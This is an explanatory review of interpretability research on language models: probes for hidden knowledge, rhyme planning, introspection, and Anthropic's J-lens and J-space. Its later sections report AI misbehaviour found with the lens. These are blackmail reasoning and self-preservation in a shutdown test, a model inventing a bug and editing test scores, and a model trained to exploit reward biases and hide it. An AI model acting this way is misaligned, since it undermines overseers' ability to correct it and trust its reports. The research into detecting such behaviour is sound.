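### Answers a model ranks correctly but does not give

Probes can also test whether a model knows a fact that it fails to state. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, began by defining what "knows" would mean. Take a question q with a set A of correct answers, such as different forms of the same name, and a set B of wrong ones. A scoring method S gives every answer a number, and the model's knowledge of the question is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

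K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (|A| × |B|), for a in A and b in B.

Gekhman and colleagues measured a model's knowledge in two ways. To measure external knowledge, they scored answers using the model's output, for example the probability it gives to the answer, or the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. To measure internal knowledge, they scored answers using a linear probe trained to separate correct answers from wrong ones based on the model's vectors. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal measure exceeds the external one.

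A question with two correct answers and three wrong ones has six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the output probabilities rank four pairs correctly, external knowledge is 0.67. If the probe ranks all six correctly, internal knowledge is 1, and the relative gap is 50%. Gekhman and colleagues found an average relative gap of 40% in three open-weight models. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

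The gap between the probe's score and the output score depends on how each is obtained. Only the probe was trained on labelled examples, so it might have learned what correct answers to a type of question tend to look like rather than extracting the model's knowledge of one fact. Asking the question better might also raise the output score and shrink the gap.

The result with 1,000 failed attempts compares recall with recognition, because the model has to read an answer before scoring it. A person who can't remember an actor's name may immediately pick it out of a list, and most people would say that this person half knows it. Even so, the result shows that sampling a model's answers, however many times, can underestimate what its vectors contain.

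### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming verse is a good test of whether a model uses information about words it has not yet written. The end of a line has to rhyme and make sense, and a writer who only starts looking for a rhyme at the last word may find that nothing fits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

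The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line. To check, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's feedforward parts using features that people can interpret. It had 30 million features, only a few of which were active at a time. They then traced backwards from the score of "rabbit" to the features that had raised it.

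An important group of these features was active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Features at "it" represented the sound to rhyme with. They activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and these later raised the score of "rabbit".

The evidence so far came from the imitation network, so Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the middle of the line as well as the ending, removing the comparison to a starving animal. When they inserted a feature for "green" from another poem, Claude ended the line with "green" even though it didn't rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that in their test on 25 poems, inserting a planned word made the model end the line with it 70% of the time.

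Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted "green" in the carrot poem, one position at a time. This intervention had an effect only at the line break. The suppression is important evidence because it removed "rabbit", which the model had put there itself, whereas inserting a word might show only that a word at the line break can influence the rhyme.

The examples were not a fair sample of the model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because Claude does not always plan. Across all their experiments, the tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because Anthropic has not published the model or the transcoder.

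### The same test on open models

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in 14 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each of three families, the probe predicted this word much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

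They then turned to activation patching. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", and moved the vectors at one position from the second run into the first. If the model used those vectors to choose its rhyme, it should now rhyme with "fear". In one successful case, it finished the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when Ma and Rui replaced the vectors at every layer:

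| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen and Llama, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but replacing everything the model held there almost never changed the rhyme. The models did not depend on this information, and apparently looked back to the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme.

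Gemma-3-27B was the exception. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the last word mattered in the early layers, and the line break mattered from around layer 30. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. The figures come from only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 67% and 2% is too large for the small sample to explain.

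Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a similar result with steering. They averaged a model's vectors over 85 lines that ended in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single position. In 23 open models, steering at the last word of the first line usually changed the rhyme. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

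Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than either Gemma model. Nobody has yet identified what in Gemma's design or training causes the difference.

Jacopin tried to reproduce Anthropic's experiment in four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and could not find a plan at the line break. Steering there had a strong but brief effect. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, the inserted word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme did not change. After he inserted "around", a typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still fit the poem's rhyme.

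Jacopin's features differed in kind from Anthropic's. He chose them for the words they make the model more likely to output, so he might have missed a plan in another form. To address this, he also replaced the whole vector at the line break with one from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably far larger than the models he could run.

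He also found a problem with this kind of steering. A random feature usually raised the score of the word it promotes most only when inserted at the last position of the prompt, though by much less than the real rhyme features did. A sharp peak at one position can therefore mean only that the output is easiest to change from there. The peak in Claude is more interesting because it came a line before the word that changed.

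### What counts as a plan

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters, while Ma and Rui find a planning site in only one model. They agree on much of the data, and their dispute is partly about what it proves to steer the model's vector at the last word of the first line. That vector records the word to be rhymed, so changing it is a lot like editing the prompt, and even a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would change its answer.

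Better evidence would come from the middle of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if an internal representation both causes a later word (forward planning) and makes the model write words that lead up to that word (backward planning).

The simplest case is the choice between "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose the article before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on such sentences. The smallest always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and removing such features made "an" less likely. In models that had got the article wrong, multiplying the features by five often corrected it. Boosting random features did not help.

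Researchers also checked whether the "accountant" feature raised the score of "an" directly. When they froze the model's other features, leaving only the direct effect, most of the increase disappeared. The feature was therefore acting mostly through other features that choose the article. This shows that the model was preparing for a later word, though only one word ahead.

Couplets gave weaker results. Steering changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger Qwen models, the largest of which normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not seem to prepare for it. With steering still on, a model was just as likely to end on the new rhyme when those words came from a line it had written without steering. Tracing the features showed that this was because the model wrote most of the line with little regard for the rhyme, then detected that the line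 was nearly over and retrieved the sound it had to match from earlier in the text.

Maar and colleagues used a different test and got a more positive result. They gave a model second lines it had written, without the first line or the final word, and had it fill in the missing word. Although nothing indicated that the text was verse, the model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering towards a new rhyme, the model chose that rhyme about as often as it chose the original rhyme for ordinary lines. For example, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to rhyme with "wing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

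The two results can both be right. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, where the steered sound was still available, so the model may have needed little information from the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues removed that source, which makes it easier to detect wording that slightly favours a rhyme. Together, the results suggest that many models favour wording that fits a rhyme, but few settle on a word at the line break and write towards it.

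Pretraining may create little pressure to plan, because the document supplies the next input even when the model's prediction is wrong. A model that predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives "an" as its next input. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but do not test, that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan because the model continues from its own output.

### Measuring how far ahead a model prepares

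The rhyme studies look for a particular word or sound. The compressed codes that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used to compare training objectives require no such target. To measure how much the codes from before an answer revealed about later ones, they counted how often each pair occurred together and estimated the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Mutual information is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. If codes A and B are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match, their mutual information is one bit. If they are independent, it is zero.

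The artificial-grammar models had a short horizon, and the mutual information had dropped to about a fifth of its starting value by ten tokens into the answer.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested whether the path-finding models keep track of solutions they do not choose. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When a model had found one correct path, they measured how much its earlier states revealed about the other. For short paths, the states revealed 7.6 times as much about the other correct path as about the decoy. For longer paths, which the model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. The prompt listed the whole graph, including the decoy, so storing the prompt would not easily explain the difference. The model had apparently done some work to distinguish paths that reach the goal, including one it never wrote down.

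Ustaomeroglu and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid using probes that learn the task themselves. It needs no classifier trained on chosen labels, but it still requires training a compression network, and the estimates depend on what that network keeps. The estimates are averages over many prompts and are meaningful only relative to others from the same experiment. They cannot show that the model uses the information, because the method does not change anything inside the model.

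In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber measure how well a model can predict its own next internal state from its earlier ones, without relating those states to later output. A state that is hard to predict contains something new, and they take this as a sign that the model has just worked something out. The measure rose with the complexity of mathematical problems and helped predict whether the model's written reasoning would be correct. It can show when a model is doing substantial work, but not what the work is about.

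### Methods compared

| Method | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A vector contains a chosen property in an easily readable form | The probe may memorise or do the work itself, and the model may never use the property |
| Logit lens | Which next token an intermediate layer already favours | Layers that store information differently give nonsense, and other content does not appear |
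| Tuned lens | The same, in models where the logit lens fails | Its training steers it towards the final prediction |
| Patchscopes and other transplants | What a vector stands for, in whole phrases | The model can add facts or guesses after the transplant |
| Mutual information | Whether earlier states are informative about later ones, without a chosen label | It gives averages that depend on the compression, and says nothing about use |
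| Transcoder features | A possible chain of steps leading to an output | The imitation network is incomplete, and published examples tend to be successes |
| Steering | Whether pushing a vector in some direction changes the output | A strong push can force behaviour the model would not otherwise produce |
| Activation patching | Whether the output depends on what differs between two runs at one position | It can miss information stored in several places, and may carry over more than the property of interest |

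## Can a model think about one thing while writing another?

When Claude chose "rabbit" a line in advance, it was preparing a word it later wrote. A person can also think about something they never write down, as when they wonder what to cook while copying out an address. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests whether Anthropic's models can do something similar.

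### Copying a sentence with aquariums in mind

Jack Lindsey asked models to write only a given sentence, such as "The old photograph brought back forgotten memories", while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version, he told them not to think about the word.

To measure the effect, Lindsey needed a vector that stood for aquariums. He gave the model the request "Tell me about aquariums", recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average vector for the same request with 100 other words. He then compared the result, c, with the vector h at each token of the copied sentence by taking their cosine similarity:

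cos(h, c) = h·c / (|h| |c|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The baseline was the similarity between h and the vectors for unrelated words.

In Claude Opus 4.1, about two thirds of the way through the layers, the similarity to "aquariums" rose well above the baseline when the model was told to think about them. It spiked on particular tokens, in no obvious pattern. When the model was told not to think about aquariums, the similarity was much lower but still slightly above the baseline.

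When told to think about the word, every model Lindsey tested represented it more strongly, on average, than at baseline or when told not to think about it. The gap between the two instructions was typically larger in the older, less capable models. Both prompts mention aquariums, so the mention alone cannot explain the gap. Lindsey also tried remarks such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", which produced a much smaller gap or none. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

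In all the older Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above the baseline in the final layer, where it could slightly raise the chance that the model would write the word. In the newer Opus 4.1, the representation had fallen back to the baseline by then, so it had essentially no effect on the output. Lindsey suggests this may be because a more capable model is so confident of the next token that its representation of that token drowns out everything else in the last layers.

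He also suspects that the models have no special mechanism for silent thought. Some attention heads attend to earlier text fairly indiscriminately and would carry "aquariums" forward regardless of the instruction. The instruction may mark the word as worth attending to, using a mechanism that developed for requests to talk about a topic.

The experiment shows that a model can represent a word while writing about something else. But Lindsey did not change the representation to see what depended on it, so the model may not have used the idea of aquariums at all. His vector also came from a model that was about to talk about aquariums, so it may partly represent a readiness to talk about them.

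### A lens for what a model could say

Researchers can look for that readiness with a later method, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Wes Gurnee, Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. The J-lens produced the word lists in the counting experiment.

Suppose a researcher makes a small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes up through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position. Through attention, it also alters the final vectors at later positions. A matrix called a Jacobian gives the size of these effects, with one entry for each pair of components in the two vectors. The J-lens uses an average of many such matrices:

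J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t.

E is the average over all starting positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts similar to pretraining data.

The averaging separates what a model could say from what it is about to say. Suppose a vector stands for France. It raises the score of "Paris" in a text where a capital city should come next, and it may raise the score of "euro" in a text about money. Averaging over many texts mostly cancels these context-dependent effects and leaves the vector's general tendency to make the model say "France", now or later.

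To read a vector, the researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and then treats it as if it had come from the last layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The J-lens would be the same as the logit lens if J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, the J-lens found that step more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. On one prompt, where the model had to identify Mars before giving its colour, the tuned lens listed "red" from the middle layers onwards but missed "Mars". The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is an advantage here because it is meant to find something other than the next token.

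When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", researchers can apply the lens to every layer at each position in its reply. The lists of words it produces are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and words about introspection appear only in later layers.

Those words could be simple associations with the request. "Halfway", also on the lists, is more informative because it fits only the middle of the count. To represent it, the model apparently had to relate the number it had reached to the number where it would stop.

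### From word directions to J-space

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction v_i in the residual stream. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough word directions could reproduce any vector at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of vectors that a few word directions can produce, in positive amounts only:

Σ_{i∈S} c_i v_i, with c_i ≥ 0 and at most k words in S.

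The number of word directions used to reconstruct a vector, k, was usually set at 25 or less. In the middle layers, about 25 word directions typically helped to reconstruct a vector more than random directions did. A vector's J-space component is the point in J-space closest to it. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's vectors beyond what random directions would explain. Most of what the model represents is therefore outside J-space, in the remainder of its vectors.

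The 25 directions represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the lens at any one point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two appeared in a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after it had read the first few, including ones it had not yet read. The model was apparently representing the category through the words that belong to it. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

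### The theory behind the tests

The researchers took their tests from global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, mostly without the person being aware of them. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, where many of those processes can use it. For example, a driver can keep a car in its lane without attending to the steering, but when she notices a strange noise, she can talk about it, remember it and decide to stop.

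Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed a version of the theory based on networks of neurons, commented on drafts of the paper. So did Michael Graziano and Hakwan Lau, who favour other theories, and philosophers including David Chalmers and Jonathan Birch. Commenting on the drafts does not mean they endorse the paper's conclusions.

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to find representations that a model can put into words. They then asked whether the model could control these representations on request, use them in silent reasoning, apply them in many ways, and do without them in routine processing.

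Most of the tests swap one word direction for another. Let V contain the directions for the original word s and its replacement t. The researchers find the amount of each in the vector, c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V, and exchange the two amounts:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ swaps the entries of c. The part of h perpendicular to both directions stays the same. If the model's behaviour changes to fit the new word, it was using something in those directions.

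### Report

To test whether Sonnet 4.5 could report what it was thinking of, researchers asked it to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Just before the model answered "Soccer", "soccer" was prominent in the lens. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

This success partly follows from the method, because the J-lens picks out directions that lead to words. A fairer test compares these directions with other representations of the same idea. The researchers made concept vectors with Lindsey's method, which doesn't use the lens, and split each one into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the vector's variation, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally strong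 swap using the remainder did so in 5%.

A model that can report a concept isn't always about to say it. In his earlier paper, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their processing, added a concept's vector to the residual stream, and asked whether they noticed anything. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

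Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test by injecting the direction for a single word while the model read the user's message. They also began the model's reply with a claim to have detected something. This made the task easier than Lindsey's, because the model only had to supply the word and did not have to notice the injection. The model named the injected concept in most trials. Injecting "lightning" did not make it say "lightning" earlier in its reply. The injection affected the output only when the reply called for the content of the supposed thought.

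### Deliberate control

The test of control repeats Lindsey's copying task with the lens. Sonnet 4.5 had to write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens listed "orange" as the top word in several layers, along with "lemon", "imagine" and "thinking". In the last layers, it listed the rest of "crookedly" instead.

The model could also do a small calculation while copying. When told to work out 3² − 2, the model produced lens readings at the same place of "arithmetic" in the earlier middle layers, then "nine" and finally "seven". Neither number appeared in the reply. The model had to compute the seven, so it was doing more than holding on to a word from the prompt.

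When the prompt neither mentioned the target nor gave an instruction about it, the target words almost never reached the top of the lens. A bare mention of the fruits or the sum was usually enough to make the target appear, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. An instruction not to think about the concept left it at about the same level as a bare mention, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant reduced it well below that level. The models therefore have some control over what enters J-space, but much of it enters without an instruction to think about it.

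Two silent tasks could also interfere with each other. When the model had to think of both citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both could appear at the same token. But when it had to think of fruit while doing the sum, the fruit and the answer almost never shared a token, and the answer appeared somewhere in the reply in only 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the sum was the only silent task.

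A question can bring information into J-space even if it doesn't name that information. In one experiment, the model read a passage set in the past. When its task was to predict the next word, it chose a past tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens. The model also used the tense when asked when the events took place, but that task called for a word for the tense, and "past" appeared in the lens as the model read the same passage.

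### Silent reasoning

In the copying task, the model could have worked out the seven without using it. The reasoning tests therefore used questions whose answers depend on a step the model doesn't write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

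On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the middle step changed the answer to match the new step in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The spider direction might have contained some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have replaced the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, so the model was using that step before it worked out the answer.

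They also repeated the comparison between J-space and the remainder. The vectors for the middle steps came from other prompts that implied the same concept, and about 10 to 15% of their variation was in J-space:

| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item: new word among the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens word directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of a separately made vector | 59% | 61% |
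| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The 28% in the third row probably overstates how much reasoning takes place outside J-space. When the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the relevant J-space content, most of its effect disappeared. Later layers had apparently used the remainder to put the concept back into J-space. These results are stronger evidence than those for report, because the definition of the lens does not guarantee that the direction for "ant" will produce the answer "6".

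A couplet gave a similar result. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was already in the lens at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which is the kind of backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen looked for and did not find in Qwen's couplets. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often Claude plans this way.

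### One representation, many uses

A workspace should make the same content available for different purposes. To test this, the researchers took several prompts about France and made the same swap in each, replacing France with China. The model then gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt.

The method worked less well for other kinds of concept. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of the 48 with countries and none of the 48 with number words. Doubling the swap's strength raised the total to 101. Swaps usually failed when the original concept was only weakly present in J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or represent them there in directions that don't match the words for them.

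The network's weights also fit the idea of a shared workspace. In the middle layers, the feedforward parts amplified word directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads seemed to specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, the model reported injected thoughts 9% of the time, down from 54%. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads.

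### Processing that bypasses J-space

Finally, the researchers tested whether the model could use information without J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, and swapped the direction for the language's name in J-space while the model read the question. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text.

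The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all these tasks, including those that did not depend on it. The lens can therefore show a word that the model is not using for the task, just as a probe can find information that the model does not use.

In another case, the character count that Claude tracks to decide where a line breaks appeared in the lens only when a question called for it. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping number directions did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from F to S, although the model never wrote a number.

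To see what depends on J-space more generally, the researchers removed its ten most active word directions at every position across a range of middle layers. They spared the directions for the ten most likely next tokens so that they would disrupt the model's reasoning, not just stop it from saying what it was about to say.

Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and its predictions on ordinary text changed much less than its answers to two-step questions. Where a prediction did change, the model often gave a plausible but generic continuation that ignored something it would have had to infer from the text, such as a botanist's nationality. In the broadest version, suppression had these effects:

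| Little or no effect | Large effect |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step questions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation |
| Finding an answer within a passage | Summarising |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on the tasks in the right-hand column. The division between routine and flexible tasks is not always intuitive, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will need J-space. Suppressing J-space hurt performance on mathematical word problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The model apparently used the written steps for some of what it would otherwise have done in J-space.

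### How post-training changes the contents

A model has a J-space before developers turn it into an assistant, so next-token prediction on ordinary text is enough to produce one. Later training changes what appears in it.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the finished Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. Both read a message from a user whose pain had gone after taking Tylenol. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, the lens in the finished model showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" before the end of the user's sentence. With a normal dose, it showed "safe". In the base model, it showed words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses. The base model gave similar replies, but it tended not to represent such reactions until it reached the reply. This fits with how fine-tuning usually doesn't score the model's predictions of the user's words, which frees those positions for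 preparing the reply.

Post-training also added signs that the model was monitoring its own behaviour. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began its reply with the choice it had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model argued for that choice, with no sign of disagreement. Yet right after the rejected choice, the word "BUT" was prominent in the lens. The word was much less prominent in the base model and when the reply began with the model's preferred choice.

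When the model was told not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept usually appeared in J-space anyway. In the finished model, the word "damn" also appeared there in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the base model. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The model may have been registering its failure, but Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation speculative because the words might be a response to the instruction and not to what happened inside the model.

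### Finding what a model does not mention

These unspoken reactions could help people check a model's behaviour. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail", and later "survival" and "threat". It also showed "fake" and "fictional".

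To find out whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and its blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In most runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. Recognising the test was therefore only one reason for its good behaviour.

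The lens also showed signs of deception during ordinary work. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one, "panic" appeared as its plan changed, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything openly describing deception. In another case, the model edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system the scores measured, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values.

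The researchers then applied the lens to a model that others had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even when the user had asked an unrelated question such as "What is 17 times 23?" It showed neither word in a version without this training, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model.

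These examples show that the lens can reveal things a model leaves out of its reply, but not how often it would miss something. Misbehaviour that training had made routine might bypass J-space, as counting characters does. The researchers also knew in advance what kind of behaviour to look for. They gave the lens to an automated investigator, which did well on four of six cases but had trouble with the other two. In one of those, it missed earlier evidence that the model had assumed a user writing in English was a Russian speaker.

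### Training words the model will not write

If a model reasons using representations of what it could say, then changing what it would say might change how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this idea with counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took 10,000 tasks, had Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and stopped it partway through.
2. They added a request to reflect, such as a question about the most honest thing to do next.
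3. They had the model write a reflection with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to write the reflection anyway. Only the tokens of the reflection counted toward the loss.

In the tests afterwards, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it wrote no reflections. In one test, the model had to report on earlier work in which an agent had failed to find a bug and invented one. In another, hidden instructions told it to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks. A language model scored the replies from 0 for openly honest to 1 for clearly deceptive:

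| Test | Original model | After training | After training, with ethical word directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens before the model replied. Removing the directions for such words reversed most of the improvement on the first test and about half of it on the second. In the original model, removing them had no effect on the first test but raised the score on the second from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the removal's effect on the second test did not depend on the new training.

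The training changed the model's behaviour without showing it any examples of the intended behaviour. The mechanism may resemble pre-caching. While processing the task, the network may prepare for a later reflection, and this preparation may affect its behaviour even when no reflection follows. But the researchers compared the trained model only with the original. Training on any ethical text might have had some of the same effect, even if the reflections had not followed the tasks.

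### Free of the next word, but not of words

J-space contains representations that have little to do with the token the model is producing, so they need not be tied to output in function. For example, "orange" does not help the model copy a sentence about a painting, and "spider" affects the answer "8" without ever appearing in the text. But researchers find these representations by their tendency to make the model say particular words, now or later, so J-space is not independent of output in general.

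The workspace's link to words may be a real feature of language models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that because a language model can only write tokens, a format already close to words is convenient for the rest of the network to use. These models also take in mostly text. People see and move as well as speak, and their conscious thoughts include images and intended movements. If this explanation is right, models that can also generate images might develop a visual part of their workspace.

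The link could also come partly from the method. A lens built from a vocabulary cannot detect a thought that has no connection to any word. If a model had something like Hurlburt's unsymbolized thinking, the J-lens might show nothing or only loosely related words. The remainder had weak effects in the swapping tests, which is evidence against the model having many such thoughts. But those tests used concepts with simple names and measured their effects on answers in words.

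The method has other blind spots:

- **Longer names.** Each direction stands for one token, so "blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot".
- **Relations between ideas.** The lens gives a list of words. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them.
- **Early layers.** In the first third of the network, the lists make little sense. Either nothing there is ready for use in words, or the lens cannot read it.
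- **Unclear lists.** Even in the middle layers, some lists mean nothing to the people reading them.

The researchers tried to read phrases rather than single words with what they call an oracle lens. They trained a second model to suggest short phrases whose vectors would add up to roughly the vector being read. At most tokens in Haiku 4.5, the phrases resembled text that might come next. At full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, they often read like comments on the situation. In the blackmail test, at the time stamp of the email announcing the shutdown, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let Haiku continue the text from that point, it wrote only what would normally follow, such as "2 hours ago". The method requires a lot of computation, and its phrases accounted for less than a third of the variation in the vectors, but the results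 suggest that a model may do more processing unrelated to its output at some tokens than at others.

Nearly all the evidence about J-space comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. As with the rhyme study, outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude itself, but Anthropic has published code for the J-lens, and the website Neuronpedia lets anyone try it on open models. Some of the results have independent precedents. Earlier work cited by Gurnee and colleagues used the logit lens to find the middle step of a two-step question, and changed the model's answer by changing that step.

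### Access and experience

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it freely in reasoning, speech and action. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it feels like to be in pain. The results on J-space concern access, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether access comes with experience. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his experiments.

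In an experiment that may seem to bear on experience, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to describe its stream of consciousness, and it used the language of thoughts and feelings. When they suppressed some of J-space, it still wrote fluently about itself but sounded detached and mechanical. Changes of the same size to other parts of its vectors had little effect.

Suppressing J-space also made the model's description of someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years more like a log of events. J-space therefore seems to help the model write about experience in general, whether the subject is itself or an imaginary person, so the change in the model's account of itself does not show that the researchers had switched off an experience. Before suppression, "thinking" was among the top ten words in more than half of the lists from that account, so it is not surprising that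 removing such directions made the model's language less personal.

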